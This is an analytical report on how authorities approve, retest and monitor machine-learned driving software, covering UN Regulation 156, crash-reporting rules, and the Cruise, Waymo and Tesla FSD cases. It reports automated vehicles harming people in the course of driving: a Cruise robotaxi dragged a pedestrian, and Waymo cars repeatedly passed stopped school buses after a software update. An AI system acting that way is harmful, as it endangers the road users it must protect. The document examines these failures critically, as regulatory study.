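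By September 2022 the carmakers' association, OICA, supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software needs approval before release if it is relevant to a type-approval. In *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the motoring federation FIA preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and called this position conservative. OICA asked why FIA held that preference but agreed with it about online learning, meaning learning that continues while the system is in use.

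CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* followed in May 2023. The two associations considered existing UN regulations still effective for the ways carmakers were using machine learning. France welcomed the paper's principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, praised the paper for the same reason and advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning. He also warned that new map data could make driving systems perform worse. A car with frozen weights can therefore still drive differently after a map update.

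Freezing models hardly restricts carmakers, because they retrain in data centres anyway. In the process Abate drew for OICA in *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, cars report findings to the maker, which develops and tests an update. If the update is relevant to an approval, a technical service also tests it, and the authority approves it before any car receives it.

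In June 2024 the World Forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The document, which is only guidance, recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless the maker resumes certification. GRVA had drafted it as a resolution but renamed it in January 2024 because the text was still immature. At that stage, Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it, while OICA wanted it endorsed.

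The considerations do not define "significantly" or completely forbid learning after sale. Another UN document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the practice more firmly, stating that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field and that retraining produces a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. The binding requirements come from UN Regulation 156.

### Regulation 156 step by step

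UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) defines software as "digital data and instruction", which includes a network's weights. The process runs as follows:

1. An authority audits the maker's procedures for updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate. If the certificate merely expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid.
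2. The authority or its technical service tests a vehicle of the type to see whether the maker has put the documented measures into practice.
3. For each update, the maker identifies the target cars, confirms that the update suits their hardware and software, and works out which other systems depend on the changed one.
4. The maker assesses whether the update affects any approved system. It has to consider whether the approval documents need changing and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification".
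5. If the update affects an approval, the maker goes to the authority. Regulation 156's own clause on modified types, which resembles those in other UN regulations, lets the authority accept that the vehicle still complies or ask the technical service for another test report.
6. The car installs the update. If installation fails, it must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

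The RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, links the software in a car to the car's approvals. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so a car can have one RXSWIN for steering and another for driver assistance. An inspector can read these numbers through the car's diagnostic port. The maker must change an RXSWIN when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two networks with different weights can therefore share a number if the maker decided at step 4 that the approval was unaffected. The maker's register would still show the change, because it lists the software versions behind each number and integrity data such as checksums. A checksum is a short code that changes when any part of a file changes.

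This register stops a car from learning by itself. The maker must be able to verify that the software in a car matches the register, and a car that had adjusted its own weights would fail that check. The regulation defines an update as a "package", so its drafters probably had in mind software that arrives from outside the car. It has no clause on self-learning, and a self-learning car has no practical way to comply. The United States has no equivalent rule, so companies there decide whether to freeze their models.

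At step 4, the maker first decides whether to seek approval for an update. An authority can audit how the maker decides and inspect the records, which must state for every update whether the maker sought approval, but it doesn't see each update beforehand. One authority can do the audit and another can grant the approval. In 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in which this split had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed requiring the same authority for both. Britain warned of huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

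Updating cars already on the road is legally more complicated, because national registration law applies to them as well as type-approval law. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, asked governments to harmonise those laws so that owners could receive updates that affect an approval. By early 2023 Germany had defined its own categories of update for registered cars. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would add software provisions to 13 regulations, including those on braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. A maker could then apply for separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, and authorities would avoid repeating tests where possible.

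### Testing a retrained network again

Software engineers check an update with regression tests, which repeat the tests the old version passed. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so a maker has no reliable way to choose which tests to skip.

It also needs a great many runs. Suppose the old network misses a pedestrian in 2 of 10,000 crossings and the new one in 1 of 10,000. For a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs per version is

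n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. This gives about 235,000 runs for each network, in which the old one would miss about 47 people and the new one about 24. At ten minutes a run, a test track working day and night would need four and a half years per version.

A smaller test often fails to identify the better network. With 10,000 runs per network, the better one would come out ahead only about six times in ten, tie about two times in ten, and look worse in the rest.

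Running both networks through identical scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed. If the new network fails only where the old one also failed, about 80,000 are enough. If the two fail in entirely different scenarios, the maker still needs about 235,000. Identical scenarios therefore help least when retraining has changed which scenarios the network fails, which is what a regression test is meant to detect.

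Simulation makes it easy to run many tests, at least where its images are a fair substitute for real ones, but reusing a test set to choose between networks still makes its scores less informative. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate networks, each with an expected 10 failures on the same test set, and releases the one with the best score. That network will typically show about 5 failures, half the expected number, purely by luck. If the team then uses the same set to choose the next update, the score becomes even less informative. A technical service can guard against this by keeping a test set that the developers never see.

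An update also reaches the whole fleet within days. The International Transport Forum warns that an update could cause a cluster of crashes, which calculations that assume independent random failures would not predict. Regulation 156 allows a maker to send the update to a few cars first but does not require it.

### What counts as a significant change

Take a maker that retrains its pedestrian detector because it misses wheelchair users. These invented figures cover a million crossings, about what 100,000 cars would meet in a day at ten crossings each:

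| Pedestrians | Crossings | Misses, old network | Misses, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 120 | 10 |
| Children at dusk | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 989,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 200 | 100 |

The overall rate falls from 2 to 1 in 10,000, as in the calculation above. Wheelchair users are far safer, and children at dusk are twice as likely to go unseen. Whether this modifies a certified function "significantly" depends on how an authority reads the word:

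| Reading | Result for the new network |
|---|---|
| The description of the function has changed | Not significant: same function, roads and speeds |
| Overall performance has got worse | Not significant: half as many misses |
| Performance has got worse for some group | Significant, if the tests are large enough to reveal it |
| Earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle | Significant, like almost any retraining |

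The first reading suits a conventional update, such as a new menu or a higher speed limit, but it would let a maker replace the entire network without telling anyone. The second relies on an average, which can hide harm to one group. The third comes closest to what people care about, but applying it takes a lot of data. Detecting the change for children takes about 23,500 crossings by children at dusk per version, and if they make up one crossing in a hundred, a random sample would need 2.35 million crossings. Detecting the improvement for wheelchair users takes only about 75 wheelchair crossings per version. The maker is therefore likely to have good evidence of the improvement long before it has any evidence of the harm.

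The fourth reading, which uses the test in Regulation 156, is the most defensible for a learned component. Nearly every retrained network would go to the authority, but the authority need not repeat the whole assessment. It could accept the old braking tests, for example, and ask for new evidence on detection. Review would delay the update, and in this example each day of delay means 110 more missed wheelchair users and 10 fewer missed children. Most of these misses would not end in a collision, but a maker could fairly complain if the review took months.

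The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If an authority allowed each version to be up to 10 per cent worse than the last, ten updates could multiply the miss rate by 2.6 without breaking the rule. Step 4 of Regulation 156 partly avoids this by requiring the maker to check whether an update alters functions compared with when the authority approved the vehicle. To detect gradual losses in performance, the maker would also have to keep the original scores and test set.

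Authorities have little help with these judgements. The British Department for Transport complained of this in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), which led to the creation of the UN expert group on AI.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a plan for changing a model before retraining it. This predetermined change control plan sets out the intended changes and how the manufacturer will validate them. One FDA example, reported by Healthcare Dive, is an intensive-care monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model to produce fewer false alarms without reducing its sensitivity. Once its tests show that the new model does this, the manufacturer can update the device under the plan.

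A similar plan for the pedestrian detector could limit the misses for each listed group, set the number of runs and name the approved version as the baseline. The maker could then quickly release a fix for wheelchair users if it met every limit. The plan would catch the change for children only if the list included children at dusk, and the maker would need thousands of such crossings to check that group alone.

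## Reporting, recalls and suspensions after approval

Testing the retrained pedestrian detector on children at dusk took about 23,500 crossings per version, which a maker would struggle to stage on a track. The 100,000 cars in that example would encounter that many in under two and a half days of ordinary driving, along with situations that nobody thought to test. Regulators therefore approve learned driving functions on partial evidence and require the maker to keep collecting evidence after approval.

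This arrangement depends on someone noticing the failures and telling an authority that can act on them. The maker holds nearly all the data, and many missed detections leave no visible sign.

### What makers have to report

Under UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer will have to monitor its vehicles in use and report to the authority that approved them. Connected Automated Driving's summary of the January draft lists critical and significant occurrences as reportable but gives no deadlines. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance of May 2026 included the thresholds for a critical occurrence and the reporting templates. That guidance is not yet final.

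The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already has a timetable, and the US equivalent is the Standing General Order:

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, as published in 2022 | Collision with an injury needing medical attention, an airbag deployment or serious damage | Without delay | Approval and market surveillance authorities, the Commission |
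| EU regulation | Other listed events that the maker has to remedy | One month | The same |
| EU regulation | All listed events, including some without a crash | Every year | The authority that granted approval |
| US order | Crash with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or an injured or uninjured pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user who was struck; for an ADS, also a towed vehicle | Five days | NHTSA |
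| US order | Other ADS crashes with damage above $1,000, and some with less | 15th of the following month | NHTSA |

Reporting an occurrence does not oblige the maker to change the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance in May 2026 under which makers would analyse every occurrence but could close one without implementing every fix they had identified. This is sensible for a learned component, because retraining it to fix one fault can cause another. But the authority has to read the maker's reasons, because the maker may close a case while the fault remains in cars on the road.

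NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers both Level 2 assistance and automated driving. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if it handed back control just before the impact. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if its sudden braking makes two others collide. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

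The 2025 amendment lengthened the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also dropped the reporting of many minor crashes and most duplicate reports from several companies about the same event. NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up on a one-day report for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, objected that the new version left out some useful reporting and did little about underreporting (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*). When the paperwork came up for renewal in 2026, NHTSA received 14 comments, many proposing changes, and left the order unchanged. It expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700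 on Level 2 systems.

These totals cannot be used to rank the makers. A company has to report only the crashes it learns about, so one whose cars send back detailed data will report more than one whose cars send nothing. The order also covers only crashes, so it does not require an operator to tell NHTSA when a driverless car runs a red light without crashing.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

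Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a minor side collision, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. No part had broken, so ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure. The car dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make it safer, as guidance on safe stopping usually recommends moving out of traffic rather than stopping in the lane.

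Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. On that estimate, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent, so a test programme of the same length would probably not have included one.

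The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for the company in January 2024. The staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The company gave reporters an account that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging.

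The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. On 26 October Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

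Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The penalties followed over the next year:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties for at least two years |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

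Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees meant to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But Cruise admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise had no driverless service to sell while it worked to regain approval. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

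The one-day deadline was still in force in October 2023, and Cruise's report was prompt but false. That supports NHTSA's later view that a few days' delay does little harm. It weakens the agency's other argument, that companies get in touch on their own after serious crashes, because Cruise did so within a day and the agency still had to find out about the dragging from the video.

### Waymo and the school buses

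American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* and other accounts trace the investigation to a media report. In its opening document, the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

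The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. By late November the district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road. The filing does not show whether the change involved retraining a network. The change to prediction exposed a fault in a rule about giving way that had not caused this problem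 before, and a maker that retested only the part it had altered could easily have missed it.

Waymo's own monitoring had recorded one event on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove past it. In October its engineers found the cause of a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that stopped the software from prioritising the duty to keep out of the way over the duty to wait for a school bus. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo owns the cars, so it had no customers to notify, and it took no cars out of service. The recall still produced a public explanation of the fault and a stated remedy that NHTSA could check.

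The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, so the Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report any of these events. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) five days later, based on a report under the order. It had taken 25 days to open the school bus investigation, which relied on a journalist's reporting.

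### Whether the update worked

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district recorded five more violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured it about the software, though the update was still reaching the fleet. The district found another after Waymo had finished the update, and by mid-January 2026 it had counted 24 in all, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

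One of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then queried a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. Requesting help in a doubtful situation is usually good design, but the update could not correct the agent's mistake.

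On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The incident rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was on the road for about three months before the update was complete, and about nine months of school followed. At an unchanged rate, roughly three-quarters of the incidents would fall in the later period, and more if the fleet drove more miles, so a bare majority would be consistent with a falling rate. The public cannot check whether the rate fell, because the total number of incidents is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

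Waymo has replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. A recall is also supposed to remove a defect, so a lower rate of incidents would not be enough if the later ones came from the same fault. If they came from other faults, Waymo may have repaired the fault it described in its filing and still have cars that pass stopped school buses.

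In July 2026, NHTSA handled a related problem without a recall. Driverless cars had been entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and the agency told all developers to present solutions by the end of the month, according to Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Crash reports can miss this harm because the person affected may be a patient several streets away. When several companies' cars share a failing, a single demand to all of them is also quicker than separate defect investigations.

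### The public as the test population

The woman in San Francisco and the students in Austin had not agreed to be part of a test. Drug trials can also miss rare side effects, but their participants give consent, and an independent board can often recommend stopping the trial. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. On 24 November 2025 an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The company "disagreed with our risk assessment" and refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district could not force Waymo to comply because Texas has barred local bodies from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. In 2025 the state also did not yet require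 an authorisation that an official could have restricted.

Defenders of early deployment reply that only deployment can reveal rare failures, and they are largely right about the Cruise crash. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that such a collision happens less than once in 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without one, six times what Cruise had driven. A track test would have found the fault only if its designer had imagined another car throwing a pedestrian under the robotaxi. Delaying deployment until designers have imagined every such scenario would also lead to more injuries, if Waymo's record is a guide.

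The reply is much weaker for school buses, which any maker could have expected its cars to encounter. Random test miles would still have been a poor way to find the fault. Twelve citations in seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a car would have about a 90% chance of finishing California's 100,000 test miles without a citation. But a maker can test with borrowed buses, as Waymo did with Austin's in December 2025, after the failures on the street. The faulty behaviour appeared only in certain circumstances, so a few runs might have missed it, but a few hundred variations on a track and in simulation would have had a good chance of finding it.

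Releasing an update to a few cars first involves the same trade-off as limiting the size of a fleet. If 5 per cent of Waymo's fleet had run the August release, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles a week and received one citation in roughly 12 weeks. Counting lesser events, such as a car that slows for a bus and then moves off, would give an earlier warning. Waymo's engineers found the cause by examining a rise in such events, after the release had reached most of the fleet.

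All of this assumes that the maker reports what it learns. In Austin the district had its own cameras, so its count did not depend on Waymo's. In San Francisco the key recording belonged to Cruise, and officials did not understand what had happened until they had the full recording. An authority that wants to rely less on makers' honesty can demand the recordings after every serious crash, compare a sample of a maker's reports with police and hospital records, or require frequent reports as a condition of approval, as the Dutch authority does by requiring monthly reports from Tesla.

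The US reporting scheme may also expand beyond crashes. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, NHTSA's planned rule on driving behaviour would identify measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. If those measures include traffic violations without a crash, companies would themselves have to report their cars' violations involving school buses.

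## End-to-end driving models: the Tesla approval and the UN debate

The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on 10 April 2026 and has required monthly reports from the company since then. FSD is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways, country roads and city streets. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to watch the road and remains responsible. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes FSD as a single end-to-end system, whereas existing rules are written for separate functions running side by side. The Dutch approval is probably the best-documented case so far of a European authority judging such a system.

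### What testers can no longer check separately

The claim tree for a robotaxi at night included the claims that the detector confirms pedestrians at 30 metres and that the planner yields to every confirmed pedestrian. The maker could test the first claim on 3,000 recorded crossings and the second in a simulator that gives the planner a ready-made list of pedestrians. An end-to-end model may have no such list for a tester to check or replace, so the two claims merge into the single claim that the car yields to pedestrians.

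Recorded images do not change when the car brakes, so the maker has to stage the crossings or generate artificial images to test the merged claim. At ten minutes a run, 3,000 staged crossings would take 500 hours on a track, and more if the maker also varied the street or the weather.

A successful run is also harder to interpret. Suppose the car stops ten times for a dummy on a zebra crossing. The network may have recognised a person, or it may have learned to stop at zebra crossings. An object list would usually show which. Without one, the tester has to repeat the runs with the crossing but no dummy, and then with the dummy but no crossing. Someone also has to think of each alternative explanation before it can be tested.

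Investigators have the same problem after a crash. A car with an end-to-end model may record only the camera images and the path it planned, without the intermediate records that helped in Tempe. Investigators could then see that the car hit someone but couldn't tell why.

### An exemption for new technology

FSD does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Traficom explains that the driver does not have to physically take part in driving, and that the car can adapt its speed to other traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. The approval also contains individual exemptions because the current rules do not fully fit an end-to-end system. In a letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council says FSD appears to go beyond what even the next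 planned amendments to Regulation 171 would allow.

The RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. Traficom and Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, describe the main steps:

1. The maker shows that the technology is at least as safe, and at least as good for the environment, as the existing rules require.
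2. The national authority grants a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. Other member states may recognise that approval while the EU procedure runs.
4. The European Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. It needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
5. If the draft passes, the approval can apply throughout the EU. If it fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

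For the first step, Tesla only had to match the safety of other supervised systems, because Regulation 171 covers cars with a supervising driver. Tesla did not have to show that FSD could drive safely alone.

According to the RDW's April explanation, Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's exemption covers roads with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, where a supervising driver often has less time to correct a mistake.

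A successful vote would also affect other manufacturers, because Article 40 would then require the Commission to adapt the rules themselves. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC therefore argues, correctly, that a vote on one company's system is in effect a decision on hands-off driving in European cities. It adds that the committee taking the decision meets behind closed doors.

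### The RDW's evidence

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, lists the evidence from an assessment that took more than 18 months:

| Evidence | Amount | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The RDW's own test runs | More than 1,000 | Behaviour in situations the testers chose |
| Testing on tracks and public roads | More than 3,000 hours | Busy cities, many road types, extreme weather |
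| Driving with FSD in Europe | 1.8 million km | How often fairly common events happen |
| Recent Teslas without FSD | Not stated | A baseline for comparison |
| Dutch driving after approval | About 24 million km by mid-June | Problems that appear with ordinary customers |

Tesla's test vehicles must have driven most of the 1.8 million kilometres, because the RDW would have had to average 600 km/h to cover that distance in 3,000 hours. The RDW says that it validated how Tesla collected the data and that its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

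A thousand runs, though a lot for one authority, are few for a car that may drive almost anywhere. If all of them had tested the same situation without a failure, the RDW could say with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails there less than 0.3 per cent of the time. Spread evenly over 100 situations, they would give only ten runs per situation, and at the same confidence a car that passed all ten could still fail there about a quarter of the time.

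Comparing Teslas using FSD with recent Teslas that lack it is sound. The cars are of similar age and have the same brakes and emergency systems, so differences between old and new vehicles do not distort the result. Tesla's American comparison was much less fair. According to *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026), Tesla compared FSD crashes in which an airbag deployed with all crashes in federal statistics that were serious enough for a tow truck.

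The drivers being compared may still differ. Schröder reports that seven road safety researchers examined Tesla's own European studies for Reuters and found that professional test drivers drove the FSD cars. A trained tester who expects mistakes will probably catch more of them than a customer on the way to work. The RDW's comparison may have the same weakness, since its FSD data also came from test vehicles.

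Crashes are too rare for 1.8 million kilometres of driving to show whether a system is as safe as human drivers. At the American benchmark that Waymo uses, human drivers would have about four injury crashes in that distance, and a system 50 per cent more dangerous would still have four or fewer about one time in four. Tesla's studies instead count events such as hard braking, sharp cornering and use of the horn. These happen often enough to compare, but nobody has shown how well they predict injuries when an end-to-end model is driving.

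A larger problem is that all this evidence measures the car and its driver together. A Traficom specialist calls the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management". An authority can therefore approve the system while knowing little about the network's mistakes, as long as drivers catch them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and drivers correct 99 per cent of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 kilometres. A much better version makes one every 10,000 kilometres, but its drivers have come to trust it and correct only 90 per cent, so the rate of uncorrected mistakes is the same. Testing either version with alert drivers would not reveal this.

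### From "safer than" to "at least as safe as"

In April the RDW wrote that FSD "is safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its June explanation it called FSD "at least as safe as" them. The June wording is close to what Article 39 requires, and the published evidence supports it better. In both versions the RDW attributes this safety to strict driver monitoring and makes no comparable claim about how well the network drives.

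The June explanation also states that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla reported 23.6 million kilometres up to 5 June, with no collisions on motorways and three on smaller roads, according to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. The RDW could not immediately confirm Tesla's figures. If they are right, the RDW must have judged that none of the three collisions was relevant.

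At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths in 24 million kilometres, so the absence of a fatal crash is almost no evidence of FSD's safety. The distance also averages only about 600 kilometres per car. In the earlier study of Volvo drivers, signs of disengagement more than doubled after a month of use, so results with FSD may well get worse after the first two months.

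### Objections from the road safety council

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent the RDW nine questions, published as ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Its letters to the Commission and to transport ministers repeat the main objections. The RDW has answered some of them in its public explanations and at an EU meeting in July:

| ETSC's objection | The RDW's position |
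|---|---|
| No public evidence shows a benefit beyond the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires | Correct use makes a positive contribution to road safety, but commercial secrecy limits what the RDW can publish |
| US regulators are investigating FSD for running red lights and for not warning drivers when glare impairs its cameras | The American and European versions are not comparable |
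| Drivers come to rely too heavily on capable assistance over months of use | The car strictly monitors eyes and hands, and eventually locks out an inattentive driver |
| It is unclear who would monitor and investigate problems in other countries | The RDW would contact that country's authorities and discuss the situation with them |

ETSC's evidence on benefits comes mainly from systems other than FSD. It cites research published in 2024 by the insurers' institute IIHS, which found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. It also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which concluded in March 2026 that drivers' overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* quotes the Board's chair as calling such systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". This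 evidence doesn't prove that FSD is dangerous, but the RDW's claim of a positive contribution needs separate evidence, and the public has not seen the data.

The RDW's point about different software versions is reasonable, since a fault in one network need not exist in another. But according to Schröder, Tesla sent its American crash statistics to European authorities. If the versions are not comparable, those statistics do not support the European approval either.

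Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given regulators misleading safety figures. The Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). The RDW denied that Tesla's data were misleading (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). The RDW told Reuters that it bases decisions "solely on an independent, comprehensive assessment", but its published explanation also describes using Tesla's data after checking them. Both statements can be true if checking a company's data counts as an independent assessment, but outsiders cannot judge how thorough the checks were.

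A second Reuters investigation in October drew on hundreds of pages of correspondence. As Schröder summarises it, a Tesla employee told the RDW in November 2024 that the company's leaders would judge the authority's goodwill by whether vehicle tests started by the end of the month. In April 2025 the RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months' work. Tesla withheld payment until it received an hourly breakdown. A week later, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the authority could reduce its testing. The RDW offered to watch some tests remotely and agreed to tell Tesla in advance which tests it planned.

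The RDW says that such contacts do not affect its independence or thoroughness. Discussing test plans is normal when a maker has to supply a car. It is a worse practice for a learned system, because the maker can tune the system to tests it knows in advance. The correspondence does not show that Tesla did this.

### Other countries and the EU vote

In May, ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reported that Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval and that Estonia had followed. Belgium and Denmark did so on 10 June. The Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour (ETSC, 2026). By 2 December, Jakobi counted twelve EU countries, with Italy the most recent.

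Finland took longer to decide. In June Traficom accepted that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted whether people could correct it in time. A driver with their hands off the wheel first has to move them back to it, and the wheel may be turning by itself. If that movement takes half a second, the car covers another 14 metres at 100 km/h. The agency was also concerned about overtaking on two-way roads, where bends and hills can block the cameras' view.

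Governments objected most to a setting that let FSD exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent. The car in the earlier wet-road example, which needed 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h, would need 54 metres from 75 km/h. Tesla justified the setting partly on the grounds that the system sometimes misreads speed limits. Traficom replied that the setting also makes deliberate speeding possible, and that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations it was not trained for. Driving at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone could easily be such a situation.

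In November the RDW approved reducing the speed margin to 10 per cent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). A 10 per cent margin on 50 km/h allows the car to travel at 55 km/h, which gives a stopping distance of 31 metres. Jakobi adds that the margin returns to zero each time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and that warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) in Europe. The RDW found that these changes would not harm how the system works, so the approval did not need amending, according to IT之家's Chinese report of the RDW's announcement, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

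These concessions all concern the name, the speed setting and the supervision of the driver. An authority can check each of them without knowing anything about the network, which may be why they were the easiest to negotiate. They reduce the harm from some mistakes and make it easier for drivers to correct others, but an authority can't tell from them how often the network makes mistakes.

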